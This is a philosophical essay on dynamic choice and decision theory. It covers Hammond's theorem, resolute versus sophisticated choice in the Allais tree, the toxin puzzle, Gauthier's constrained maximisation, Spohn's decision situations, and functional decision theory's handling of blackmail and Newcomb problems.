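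The theorem depends on the requirement that probabilities be above zero. If the agent had no chance of reaching some choice point, her choice there would not affect the consequences of her plan. Both options would therefore be acceptable there under the third premise, and so everywhere under the second. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), Hammond explains that he excludes zero probabilities to avoid the trivial conclusion that an agent need not regret anything.

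That paper restates the argument in terms of regret. Hammond means regret over mistakes the agent could have foreseen, not over bad luck after a reasonable gamble. He takes an example from Savage, who had Allais's preferences himself until he decided they were a mistake. A man is buying a car for $2,134.56. With a radio it would cost $2,228.41, and the difference seems trifling next to the price of the car. But he realises that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio. He has to pay for the car either way, so its price shouldn't affect how much he will pay for a radio. Savage thought that the shared part of two gambles likewise shouldn't affect the choice between them.

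The analogy is good if the shared part is irrelevant, but someone with Allais's preferences can reply that it isn't. In the rich version, gambling means giving up a guaranteed million for a chance at a better prize. In the poor version, she will probably get nothing anyway, and gambling only raises the chance of getting nothing from 89% to 90%. The price of the car has no comparable effect on what adding a radio does for the man.

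Hammond's theorem also does not show that everyone who learns something and then chooses again must maximise expected utility. The naive and sophisticated agents meet the second premise, because they consider only what lies ahead of them. They violate the third, because they would take the million if they had to choose a complete plan before the draw, but they gamble if they reach the choice point without being bound to a plan. The resolute agent meets the third premise, because she gets the same result from the tree as from a choice made in advance. She violates the second, because at the choice point she does something she wouldn't do if she faced that choice on its own.

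Completeness also requires little. Hammond assumes that the rule always allows at least one option, because doing nothing is itself an option and so an agent can't avoid deciding. Her behaviour can then be described as if she ranked everything, but this doesn't show that she has an opinion about every comparison. Many philosophers think of preferences as judgments that explain choices, rather than as the choices themselves.

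The theorem also doesn't specify what counts as a consequence. If fairness counts, as it does for the mother with one treat and two children in Diamond's example, the first premise requires a rule for choosing in decision trees that could not occur. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem similarly required preferences over impossible lotteries.

### Can an unreached branch still matter?

Edward McClennen and Mark Machina both reject the idea that an agent partway through a decision tree should treat the rest of it as a new problem. Hammond builds this idea into his framework by describing an agent at a later point as "confronted in effect with a fresh" tree.

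In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) derives ordering and independence from several conditions that each look plausible. He argues that these conditions can conflict, and that weakening them to avoid the conflict undermines the usual foundations of the theory. They include dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to do what she planned to do, and separability, which requires her to choose at a later point as she would if her problem began there. In the chapter *Consequentialist constructions*, he argues that Hammond's consequentialism implicitly relies on closely related conditions. McClennen's resolute agent keeps dynamic consistency and gives up separability.

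McClennen's defence of resolute choice is pragmatic. The resolute agent gets the best available result, judged by the preferences she had before the draw, without paying to bind herself. In a later chapter, *Connections*, he presents resolute choice as a solution for agents whose way of evaluating gambles doesn't fit expected utility theory, and he does not claim that everyone needs to be resolute.

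The obvious objection is that the resolute agent acts against her present preference. At the choice point she scores the gamble at 1.24 and the million at 1. The other 89 tickets have been ruled out, and nobody will be harmed if she changes her mind. It is hard to see why she should choose an option she thinks is worse because of a possibility that no longer exists. She would have done well to commit herself beforehand, but that doesn't show that she has a reason to take the million now.

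McClennen can reply that the score of 1.24 comes from treating the choice point as a new problem, which he disputes. If she is carrying out a plan, the preference that matters is the one she forms in light of that plan. This answers the charge of inconsistency only if she can form such a preference. If she can, a sophisticated agent should take that into account when predicting her own behaviour, and she would not need to pay $1,000. The disagreement between sophisticated and resolute choice is then partly about what the agent can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise suggests that the dispute may reflect different interpretations of the decision tree.

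Machina argues that the agent's later preferences can depend on the risks she has run. For an agent whose preferences violate independence, a risk she bore that didn't come about is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but it is still relevant. At the choice point, she should still evaluate her options as parts of the whole gamble. In the rich version, she then compares 1 with 0.985, as she did before the draw, and prefers the million. She therefore carries out her plan without acting against any present preference.

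Diamond's example makes this more intuitive. Suppose the mother has tossed the coin and Abigail has won. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat outright, and asks her to toss again. If she considered only what could still happen, she would have to agree, and agree again after every toss. The natural answer is that Benjamin has had his chance, which explains why giving Abigail the treat is now fair, even though that chance is over.

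If the fair toss counts as part of the outcome, the mother has no reason to toss again, even if she considers only the future. Her refusal could therefore reflect either her values or her way of choosing over time.

Machina's approach needs some limit on which past risks count. Most people have survived many risks, and it would be strange if someone's choice between two investments depended on whether she might have died of measles as a child. An agent who counts past risks has to decide which of them belong to the gamble she is now completing. This is easy with a coin toss for a treat, but in ordinary life it is often unclear when a gamble began.

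### Distinct questions with linked answers

Whether Buchak's rule is coherent depends on how the agent who follows it makes and keeps plans. Given the same utilities and risk function, a naive agent can lose money whatever happens, a sophisticated agent pays for something she could have had for free, and a resolute agent avoids both losses.

A 2026 essay generalises this observation, arguing that the scoring, supposition and timing questions are distinct but that demands for consistency "entangle" their answers. In one result, an agent foresees a whole finite tree, scores complete plans, and carries out the best one. If her scoring rule prefers any plan that does at least as well as another in every state and better in at least one, no series of trades in the tree can leave her worse off in every state than if she had refused them all. The essay describes its technical appendix as unverified,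 but this result is easy to check, because refusing every trade is one of the plans she considered and a plan that does worse in every state would have scored lower. The guarantee no longer holds if someone makes her an offer that she didn't foresee.

The value of information shows the same dependence. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who maximises expected utility and updates her beliefs in the standard way will never pay to avoid free evidence. His proof assumes, among other things, that looking at the evidence does not affect the payoffs. Peter Wakker showed in 1988 that an agent who violates independence may prefer not to know. For instance, suppose the agent in the rich version of the Allais tree can choose between the million and the gamble either before or after she learns whether she has one of the 11 tickets. If she chooses before, she takes the million, which scores 1. If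 she learns first and then recalculates, she will gamble, which scores 0.985 when evaluated before she learns. She would therefore pay a little to stay ignorant, although a resolute agent could learn first and still take the million.

An agent who maximises expected utility can also avoid information because of her supposition rule. Suppose she follows EDT in Newcomb's problem and can look inside the opaque box before choosing. Whatever she sees, taking both boxes will then get her $1,000 more, so she expects that she would take both and that the predictor has foreseen this. She therefore expects to get $11,000 on average if she looks and $990,000 if she doesn't, so she would pay up to $979,000 to avoid a free look. Michael Nielsen proved in 2024 that, under his assumptions, free information never has negative value if and only if the agent updates in the standard way and uses a particular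 causal supposition rule.

The scoring and supposition questions can interact even when an agent makes only one choice. An agent who follows CDT takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem whatever her risk function, because doing so gets her $1,000 more in every state. If she uses EDT's supposition rule and her utility is proportional to money, her risk function can matter. With a 99% accurate predictor and r(p) = p², taking one box scores $980,100 and taking both scores $1,100, so she takes one. But if she were so cautious that r(0.99) − r(0.01) was below 0.001, she would take both.

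Brian Weatherson's *single-choice principle* links planning to acting in problems where the agent makes only one real choice. If it is rational for her to plan to do something on reaching a certain point, it must be rational to do it when she gets there. On this view, "What should I do if I draw one of the 11 tickets?" and "I have drawn one of the 11 tickets, so what should I do?" are the same question. Weatherson argues that the principle requires Buchak's risk function to be r(p) = p. With further assumptions, he also derives a version of CDT on which an acceptable option must still look acceptable once the agent supposes she will choose it.

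In the Allais tree, the principle rules out Buchak's agent only if the agent faces the same problem at the choice point in the rich and poor versions. Machina would deny this. He could say that the agent has run different risks in the two versions, so it is rational to take the million in one and gamble in the other, both in advance and at the choice point. Weatherson accepts that violating his principle need not expose anyone to a sure loss, so the principle depends on how plausible it is to treat the two questions as one.

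Resoluteness does not solve every problem for Buchak's rule. Richard Pettigrew, Catrin Campbell-Moore and Jason Konek argued in 2025 that risk-weighted rules can undermine themselves when an agent uses them to choose which decision rule to follow, and resoluteness may not prevent this.

These results restrict how the parts of a decision theory fit together, but they place few limits on what an agent may value. She can care about money, treats or fairness and still have a compatible scoring rule, supposition rule and way of handling plans. To that extent, values and decision rules can still be paired freely, as long as "decision rule" means the whole combination. Her attitude to risk is harder to classify. If it is part of her rule, the conflict in the Allais tree is between two parts of the rule. If it is one of her values, some values fit badly with choosing afresh at every point, and how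 she should treat her plans depends on what she cares about.

Neutral justification is harder to defend. The naive agent's losses show that she has to give up either her risk function or her habit of calculating afresh, but they don't show which. To choose, she needs a view about whether a risk she has already run can affect the value of her present options, and people who disagree about that may simply care about different things.

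## Choosing an act and choosing a disposition

In the Allais tree, the resolute agent does well because she tends to carry out her plans, even though taking the million looks like a mistake when she considers it on its own. One could therefore assess her *disposition*, her settled tendency to choose in a certain way, instead of her individual acts. Moral philosophers have faced the same question in debates about utilitarianism.

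Act utilitarianism holds that an act is right if and only if no alternative would produce more well-being overall. A common objection is that anyone who tried to work this out before every act would waste time, make mistakes and be a poor friend. In 1971, R. Eugene Bales replied that the theory offers a *criterion of rightness*, which distinguishes right acts from wrong ones, and doesn't also have to serve as a decision procedure. A utilitarian can keep her promises out of habit if she does more good that way than by calculating. J. J. C. Smart distinguished right acts from rational ones, holding that an act's actual consequences determine whether it is right and its expected utility determines whether it is rational (Eggleston 2017, in *Decision Theory*).

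Peter Railton described a married couple, Juan and Linda, who live in different cities. Linda is feeling low, and Juan pays for an extra trip to see her, although the money would do more good if he gave it to charity. A utilitarian can say that the trip was wrong and still hope that Juan remains the kind of husband who would make it, because a man who always weighed his wife's needs against a charity's might do less good over his life.

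Derek Parfit similarly argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. In his example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe, and the police are still some way off. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a short while. Because he loves his children, he now begs the robber to kill them, and he might burn his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by staying. Taking the drug was therefore rational, even though what the man does under its influence is irrational.

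### The toxin puzzle

The man in Parfit's case has a drug that changes his disposition. Without one, an agent who would benefit from being disposed to do something usually has to decide to do it, which can be surprisingly hard.

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers an agent a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but have no lasting effects. He will pay her $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, which will be in her account hours before she is due to drink.

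She would accept a day of illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make her ill. She can't form the intention tonight while planning to change her mind tomorrow, because someone who plans to change her mind doesn't intend to drink. The contract also rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, arranging to forget the facts, or signing away her fortune if she doesn't drink.

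Kavka explains this by treating an intention as a disposition to act that is based on reasons for acting. The agent has an excellent reason to *intend* to drink but no reason to *drink*. She can't form an intention just because having it would benefit her, any more than she can believe something just because believing it would benefit her.

The puzzle resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, with a scanner in place of the driver. But the driver tries to predict whether the hitchhiker will pay, while the scanner detects only what the agent intends at midnight. If something unforeseen changed her mind at dawn, she would still keep the money.

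A resolute agent can form the intention to drink the toxin, because she treats the fact that drinking is part of her plan as a reason to drink. She then collects the million and is ill for a day. Kavka doesn't count being part of a plan as a reason, since he looks for reasons in the act itself and its consequences. So the toxin puzzle can't settle whether resolute choice is rational, but it does show that an agent who recognises only Kavka's kind of reason cannot get the million without a trick.

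### Gauthier's two kinds of agent

David Gauthier built a theory of morality on the idea that the right disposition can pay. Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, responds to a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, the Foole, who asks why anyone should keep an agreement when breaking it would be more profitable. Gauthier compares two dispositions:

- A *straightforward maximiser* always does what is best for her given what she expects others to do. In a prisoner's dilemma she defects, which for Twinky and her clone means confessing.
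- A *constrained maximiser* cooperates if she expects enough cooperation from others to leave her better off than she would be if everyone defected. Otherwise, she acts like a straightforward maximiser.

(Gauthier also requires the terms of cooperation to be close to those of a fair bargain. In a simple prisoner's dilemma, the fair bargain is for both to cooperate.)

Suppose first that everyone can see everyone else's disposition. A straightforward maximiser then never finds anyone to cooperate with. A constrained maximiser does no worse when she meets a straightforward maximiser and does better when she meets someone like herself, so constraint is the better disposition as long as there is any chance of meeting another constrained maximiser.

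Parfit pointed out that an early version of the argument assumed this kind of transparency. According to *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky 2006), Gauthier responded by assuming instead that people are *translucent*, so that others can detect their dispositions fairly well but not with certainty.

Let the payoff be 1 for defecting against someone who cooperates, 2/3 each for mutual cooperation, 1/3 each for mutual defection, and 0 for cooperating with someone who defects. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward maximiser for one of her own kind while he recognises her. Each agent's prospects are then as follows:

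| | Meeting a constrained maximiser (chance r) | Meeting a straightforward maximiser (chance 1 − r) |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximiser | 2/3 with chance p, otherwise 1/3 | 0 with chance q, otherwise 1/3 |
| Straightforward maximiser | 1 with chance q, otherwise 1/3 | 1/3 |

Both agents start from a payoff of 1/3. A constrained maximiser gains 1/3 whenever she cooperates with another and loses 1/3 whenever a straightforward maximiser exploits her. A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 whenever he exploits someone. Their expected utilities are:

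- Constrained: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3
- Straightforward: 1/3 + 2rq/3

The first is larger if rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq. Dividing by rq gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r

For example, let p be 0.8 and q be 0.2, so that p/q is 4. If half the population is constrained, the threshold is 3, and constrained maximisers do better than straightforward ones, averaging 0.433 against 0.4. If only a quarter is constrained, the threshold rises to 5, and constrained maximisers do worse, averaging 0.35 against 0.367. The threshold never falls below 2. If people are so hard to read that p is less than twice q, constrained maximisers therefore do worse even when everyone else is constrained.

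The threshold also depends on the payoffs. If mutual cooperation is worth a and mutual defection b, with the best and worst payoffs still at 1 and 0, the condition becomes

p/q > (1 − b)/(a − b) + [(1 − r)/r] × b/(a − b)

Suppose half the population is constrained. An agent for whom cooperation is worth 0.9 and mutual defection 0.1 needs p/q to exceed only 1.25. If cooperation is worth 0.4 and mutual defection 1/3, she needs it to exceed 15. This is a problem for neutral justification, because two people could live in the same society, be equally good at reading others, and still have good reason to adopt different dispositions if they value the outcomes differently.

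### What the model leaves out

Gauthier's calculation leaves out the case where one constrained maximiser recognises another but isn't recognised in return, so the first cooperates and the second defects by mistake. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds such accidents to the model. With the payoffs used here, they don't weaken Gauthier's argument. If each party is equally likely to be the victim, each gets 1/2 on average, compared with 1/3 if both had defected.

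A more serious difficulty is that Gauthier treats r as fixed. *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff 1993) finds this inconsistent, because Gauthier's agents know that other people's acts depend on what they expect of one another, yet choose their own dispositions as though everyone else's were already settled. Franssen concludes that Gauthier's argument works only for a single agent who joins a population that follows simple rules rather than choosing rationally.

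With p still at 0.8 and q at 0.2, if everyone else is constrained, a constrained maximiser averages 0.6 and a straightforward one 0.467. If nobody else is constrained, a constrained maximiser averages 0.267 and a straightforward one 0.333. So nobody has a reason to switch in either a fully constrained or a fully straightforward population, and Gauthier's condition doesn't explain how a straightforward population would become constrained. Choosing a disposition has become an *assurance game*, in which each person prefers to cooperate if the others do. Uzan-Milofsky reports that Gauthier later came to think that a theory of cooperation should start from the assurance game rather than the prisoner's dilemma.

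Even two constrained maximisers who can see each other's dispositions perfectly might not cooperate. Each will cooperate if and only if she expects the other to, so they could both cooperate, or both defect because neither expects the other to cooperate. One could define a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with constrained maximisers, but that would be circular. Richmond Campbell proposed avoiding this circularity by testing whether a person is ready to return cooperation when she moves second and has seen the other's move. Mintoff objects that someone might pass this test and still be too suspicious to cooperate when both have to move at once. A constrained maximiser who relied on the test would then knowingly cooperate with someone who was going to defect.

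The model also assumes that people interact in pairs, so a constrained maximiser can cooperate with one person and defect against another. Uzan-Milofsky gives the example of athletes who have all agreed not to take steroids. If one athlete suspects a single rival of cheating, he can't take steroids against that rival and stay clean against everyone else.

These problems concern whether being constrained benefits the agent. It clearly does in some populations, such as one where almost everyone is constrained and people can easily tell each other's dispositions. Someone could accept this and still deny that cooperating is rational.

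### From a rational disposition to a rational act

According to Eggleston, in orthodox decision theory the rationality of an act depends on its outcome. For Gauthier, it depends on the rationality of the disposition behind the act, which depends on the outcomes of having that disposition. So if a disposition to constrain oneself benefits the agent, each cooperative act it leads to is rational, even one that itself leaves the agent worse off.

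Parfit's robbery looks like a counterexample to the claim that rational dispositions lead to rational choices, since it was rational for the man to become disposed to burn his manuscripts, but burning them is not rational. Gauthier replies that imperfect agents may have good reason to dispose themselves to choose irrationally, and that such cases show nothing about perfect agents. As Mintoff quotes him, "If her dispositions to choose are rational, then surely her choices are also rational."

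The answer works for someone who binds herself because her will is weak. It works less well for the robbery, because the man reasoned well until he took the drug, and the robber was using that against him. Gauthier could say that the drug took away the man's ability to choose rather than giving him a new disposition. But even without a drug, a disposition can benefit the person who has it and still lead to terrible choices.

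Thomas Schelling described a small country that deters a much larger neighbour by being disposed to fight any invasion, however hopelessly. Suppose the country would lose 100 if conquered, and another 20 if it fought, without changing the result. Suppose also that being disposed to fight lowers the chance of an invasion from 50% to 5%. The country then loses 0.05 × 120 = 6 on average with the disposition and 0.5 × 100 = 50 without it, so the disposition is well worth having. But if the neighbour invades anyway, the country loses 120 by fighting and only 100 by surrendering.

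Kavka, in a review that Mintoff quotes, uses this case to argue that a rational disposition can lead to irrational acts, and he thinks constrained maximisation is another such disposition. Gauthier had already accepted the opposite conclusion for nuclear weapons in 1984. He held that if a policy of retaliation is rational, then retaliating is rational even after deterrence has failed. He defended this in three ways:

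- He argued that his critics agreed with him in substance and only described the act differently. David Lewis denied this. To call an act irrational is to say that the agent should not do it, and Lewis thought she should adopt the intention to retaliate and should not retaliate.
- He doubted that a rational agent could form an intention that she believed it would be irrational to carry out. The toxin puzzle gives this point some force. However, Kavka can reply that the agent makes herself irrational in forming the intention, which is just what Parfit's man does with the drug.
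- He held that a fully rational agent assesses the largest possible segments of her activity, and judges individual acts by the policies they belong to. Kavka agreed that plans and policies are useful, but thought that an agent should reconsider when the stakes are high and a policy can no longer do what she adopted it for.

Kavka's exception seems right for retaliation, but it also applies to Parfit's hitchhiker. Once she reaches the city, her willingness to pay has already got her the ride, and $1,000 may be a lot of money to her. If she would reconsider then, the driver will probably leave her behind. Gauthier therefore needed a principle that would let her keep the promise without requiring a country to start a pointless nuclear war.

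### From dispositions to plans

Uzan-Milofsky describes how, in 1993, Gauthier stopped defending *Morals by agreement* and turned to intentions, plans and resolute choice. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier proposed that an agent deciding whether to continue with a plan should ask whether she can expect to do better by carrying it out than she would have expected to do if she had never adopted it.

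The agent in the toxin puzzle passes this test. If she drinks, she ends up with a million dollars and a day's illness, which she prefers to having neither. The hitchhiker passes as well, because she is better off alive and $1,000 poorer than she would have been in the desert. The small country doesn't pass, so it should surrender. It would lose 120 by fighting after the invasion, whereas without the threat it would have expected to lose only 50.

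In the blackmail case from the first section, suppose the agent plans to refuse but receives the threat anyway. If she refuses, she loses 100. If she had been ready to pay, she would have expected to lose 9.9. Under Gauthier's test, she should abandon her plan and pay. The test therefore gives the same answer as functional decision theory in the hitchhiker case but a different one in the blackmail case.

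The new test has a drawback. If the neighbour can tell that the country would surrender, the threat won't deter it, and the country expects to lose 50 rather than 6. An agent who abandons plans once they have gone badly loses most of the benefit of threatening others who can predict her.

It is also unclear why the agent should care about the comparison. Michael Bratman objects that she can only decide what to do from now on, and by the afternoon she can no longer change the fact that she adopted the plan. Resolute choice faces a similar objection in the Allais tree. Gauthier's test limits how much such an agent can lose, but it doesn't explain why she should drink the toxin once she has the money. Gauthier kept revising his view, and by 2013 he no longer identified rational interaction with each person maximising her own utility.

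### A new rule for the same preferences

Throughout these changes, Gauthier tried to secure cooperation by changing how agents choose while leaving their preferences alone. A constrained maximiser still assigns a utility of 1 to exploiting her partner and 2/3 to cooperating. If the payoffs fully describe what she cares about, she passes up an outcome she prefers when she cooperates. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, accordingly describes her as modifying her decision-making procedure.

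This differs from giving her a conscience. If guilt reduced the value of exploiting her partner from 1 to 0.6, a straightforward maximiser would cooperate whenever she expected her partner to. Her decision rule would stay the same, but the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

A person's decision rule and her values are easier to distinguish in theory than in practice. Uzan-Milofsky points out that Gauthier's just person also acquires feelings, and is moved to do something because it is just. An observer who saw her cooperate could explain it by her rule or by her feelings, much as a dinner guest's politeness could be treated as part of the outcomes she values or as a norm she follows. Uzan-Milofsky also argues that Gauthier's notion of full rationality already includes impartiality, because it requires bargainers to pursue mutual advantage. If so, Gauthier has built some values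 into the rule and has not derived morality from rationality alone.

### Letting the decision situation into the reasoning

Gauthier compares dispositions from outside, as if an agent could choose one before she had any. Wolfgang Spohn tries to include the agent's own way of choosing in her deliberation. Decision theorists usually define a strategy as a plan that makes each act depend on what the agent has observed, as a chess player's moves depend on the position. Spohn argues in *Strategic Rationality* that a strategy should make her acts depend on her future *decision situations*, which include her beliefs, her desires and anything else that determines what it is rational for her to do.

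An agent's beliefs and desires can change without her observing anything, as when she forgets a fact, acquires a taste for wine or becomes addicted. A former smoker turns down a cigarette, even though he might enjoy it, because he is afraid of becoming addicted again. The standard formula for the expected utility of a strategy applies only when the strategy and outside events together determine what the agent will do. In these cases, her acts also depend on what she will believe and want by the time she acts.

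Spohn's solution is for the agent to classify her possible future decision situations as superior, inferior or incomparable to her present one. Roughly, she should seek the superior ones, guard against the inferior ones, and not mind the incomparable ones. Getting information usually leads to a superior situation, and being brainwashed leads to an inferior one.

In the toxin puzzle, the agent will want the same things tomorrow afternoon as she does at midnight, and she will know more. That suggests her afternoon situation will be superior, so she should follow the judgment she makes then. In that case, she won't drink the toxin and can't now intend to. She could call the afternoon situation inferior because it leads her to abandon a useful plan, but that assumes the plan is worth keeping after she has gained its benefit.

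Spohn grants that his theory remains quite formal until one says more about which situations are superior. Some comparisons depend only on the quality of the agent's beliefs, but others, such as whether it would be better to want different things, depend on her present values. In those cases, specifying her strategy requires a judgment about her future values, so this rule is harder to separate from what she cares about than the standard rule is.

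In a 2012 paper, Spohn applied a related idea to Newcomb's problem. He included the agent's decision situation in her own causal model of the problem, as a cause of both her act and the prediction. He argued that a causal decision theorist who reasons with this model should take one box.

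## Functional decision theory and the choice of a procedure's output

Spohn's agent takes one box because her decision situation causes both her act and the prediction. *Logical decision theories* reach the same choice but replace that common cause with a mathematical function. This *decision function* takes the agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. According to these theories, she should choose as if she were determining the function's output, both in her own head and wherever someone else computes or accurately models it.

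The family includes updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in a blog post in 2009, and timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky set out in 2010. Functional decision theory (FDT) came later. One reply to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, an essay by the philosopher Will MacAskill, describes FDT as an umbrella term for the whole family and its vagueness as partly deliberate. The theories differ on whether the agent chooses a single act or a whole policy, and on how she should work out what would happen if her function returned a different output. Most of the criticism concerns one version, which Yudkowsky and Soares wrote as a formula.

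### The formula

Suppose two calculators are each working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can infer that the other shows 7336 too, although neither affects the other. Both displays depend on the same sum, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*. If both calculators are pink only by coincidence, painting one green would leave the other pink. An agent who follows FDT takes connections like the shared sum into account when she considers an option, but ignores those like the shared colour.

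In the notation used so far, FDT scores an act A as

EU(A) = Σ P(o | do(F(x) = A)) × u(o)

where F is the agent's decision function, x is what she has observed, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. The *do* operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent represents the world as a graph, with an arrow from each thing to whatever depends on it. She sets F(x) to A, follows the arrows outward, recalculates everything she reaches, and leaves the rest alone.

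The matching formula for CDT is

EU(A) = Σ P(o | do(act = A), x) × u(o)

An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) sets her own act, while one who follows functional decision theory (FDT) sets the output of her decision function. Other people's acts and forecasts may depend on that output, as may her own act. The CDT agent first uses her observation x to rule out everything that conflicts with it. The FDT agent uses x only to identify which output she is setting, so she can consider an output that would probably have kept her from observing x.

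In the twin dilemma, Twinky's graph has arrows from F to her act and her clone's act, and from both acts to her prison sentence. If she sets F to "stay silent", both stay silent and she serves one year, whereas if she sets it to "confess", both confess and she serves five, so she stays silent.

She doesn't need to be certain that the clone computes her function. Suppose she gives this probability m, and otherwise expects the clone to act independently and stay silent half the time. Her expected sentence is m × 1 + (1 − m) × 5.5 years if she stays silent and m × 5 + (1 − m) × 2.5 years if she confesses. She therefore stays silent if m is above 3/7, or about 43%.

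An agent who follows EDT also stays silent, but the two theories differ when a correlation doesn't come from a shared function. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a homeowner who hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. A perfect predictor, known for honesty, finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either the house is sound and she will pay on reading the letter, or the house has termites and she won't pay. The letter explains all this.

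Under EDT she pays, because once she has the letter, paying is proof that her house is sound. Under FDT she refuses, because in her graph her decision function affects whether the letter arrives and whether she pays, but not whether the house has termites. Being ready to pay would cost her $1,000 whenever the house was sound and would never prevent termites.

### Blackmail

Suppose the agent in the blackmail case has already received the threat, so x is "threat received". If she sets F(x) to "pay", the blackmailer makes the threat unless he errs, which happens 1% of the time. If she sets it to "refuse", he makes the threat only if he errs. Since paying loses her 10 and exposure loses her 100, her losses are:

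| | Expected loss before the forecast | Loss once the threat has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 | 10 |
| Refuse | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | 100 |

CDT and EDT use the right-hand column once the threat has arrived. FDT still uses the left-hand column, so the agent refuses and loses 100, even though she can see that the blackmailer has made a mistake.

The agent's refusal depends on the expected losses. If the blackmailer errs with probability e, refusing loses 100e on average and paying loses 10(1 − e), so she pays if e is above 1/11, or about 9%. A commenter on Schwarz's post stressed that FDT gives a definite answer to how unreliable a blackmailer has to be before she pays. Schwarz agreed, but pointed out that she would still refuse to pay $1 to avoid ruin if the blackmailer were reliable enough.

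The same reasoning leads her to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker and to take only one box in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and she can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that these two problems are equivalent, because in each, the agent gets something worth $1,000,000 if a predictor expects her to give up $1,000 afterwards. They suspect that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are responding to how the stories are told.

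### What happens to the agent's values

Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a way of maximising expected utility, like its rivals. In Joyce's terms, they offer another standpoint for assessing acts, not a new theory of value. Twinky still cares only about her own prison sentence, and the blackmailed agent still thinks exposure is ten times as bad as paying. FDT changes what they imagine would be different if they chose a given option.

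Of the three questions a decision theory has to answer, FDT therefore gives a new answer to the supposition question but not to the scoring question. In the blackmail case, it also gives a new answer to the timing question, because the agent still considers possibilities that her observations have ruled out. The twin dilemma needs only the new supposition rule. Free pairing still holds in both cases, since the formula works with any utility function.

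But the agent's values now have a second role, because her goals are among the inputs to her decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares make this explicit in their model of the smoking lesion, which has two decision functions with separate outputs. One is for agents with the lesion, who value smoking at $1,000, and the other is for agents without it, who value smoking at −$1. An agent's values therefore help determine which function she computes, and so whose choices she can treat as varying with hers.

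Suppose Twinky's clone reasoned exactly as she does but wanted to minimise their combined sentence. The clone would apply the same rule to different goals, so Twinky could not simply assume that they would reach the same answer. Even in the ordinary case, where each wants a short sentence for herself, they compute the same function only if "a short sentence for me" counts as the same goal for both.

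FDT's supposition rule refers to values, although FDT doesn't merge values with the decision rule. To know what Twinky should imagine as different, one has to know what she and the clone each want. CDT doesn't require this, because its supposition rule depends only on what her act would cause.

Schwarz doubts that Joyce's framework covers FDT. Joyce's representation theorem assumes that when an agent supposes an act, her probabilities stay coherent and she becomes certain that she performs the act. He thinks FDT fails both conditions.

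### Scoring an act by cases where nobody performs it

When the blackmailed agent supposes that her function returns "refuse", she mostly imagines never getting the threat, in which case there is nothing to refuse. Schwarz points out that in ordinary English, "if she were to refuse, she would refuse" is trivially true. So FDT cannot be evaluating refusal by what would happen if she refused. He recommends that FDT's defenders talk only about what would happen if the function had a certain output.

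That would make the theory clearer but leave his main complaint in place. She has already received the threat, so avoiding it is not one of her options. He thinks how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to what one should do in it.

Defenders reply that her losses depend on what she would do if blackmailed, which may never happen, so it makes sense to assess that response by its effect on whether she is blackmailed. Another commenter pointed Schwarz to a stronger version of the argument, in which someone reading the threat can't be sure that she is the real victim. She might be the hypothetical version that the blackmailer is considering, and if she would refuse, she probably is. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him merely hypothetical.

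*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) adds that we can stipulate that the blackmailer's model isn't conscious. It also points out that a selfish agent who found herself inside the model would have no reason to care about the person outside it. The reply would therefore justify refusing only for agents who care about their real counterparts, so this defence of FDT's rule would depend on what the agent values.

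### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

If Twinky's function returns "stay silent" on some input, it does so necessarily. Supposing that it returned "confess" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and say that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions.

Schwarz explains why it is hard to specify what would follow if a decision function returned an output that it does not in fact return. This supposition is mathematically false. When mathematicians suppose something false, as in the proof that there is no largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. An agent who did this in Newcomb's problem could conclude that if her function returned "take both", the opaque box would be empty, and also that it would hold a million dollars or a round square. She could avoid this by staying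 certain of basic arithmetic, but basic arithmetic entails that her supposition is false, so her probabilities would be incoherent.

It is also unclear how much else she should change. Her function may give one answer in Newcomb's problem and another in an unrelated problem. If she can't vary the first answer while holding the second fixed, she may choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in the other.

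Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians can reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. FDT also needs only a graph of what depends on the function's output, not a general theory of impossible suppositions, just as CDT needs a causal graph.

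The comparison with mathematicians is only partly reassuring, because mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true. Someone who has followed FDT for years may be almost certain what her function will return, but she still has to suppose that it returns something else. The comparison with CDT is also limited, because Pearl explained how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, while Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody has done the same for the graphs FDT requires. Until someone does, what FDT recommends depends on judgments about which arrows to draw in those graphs.

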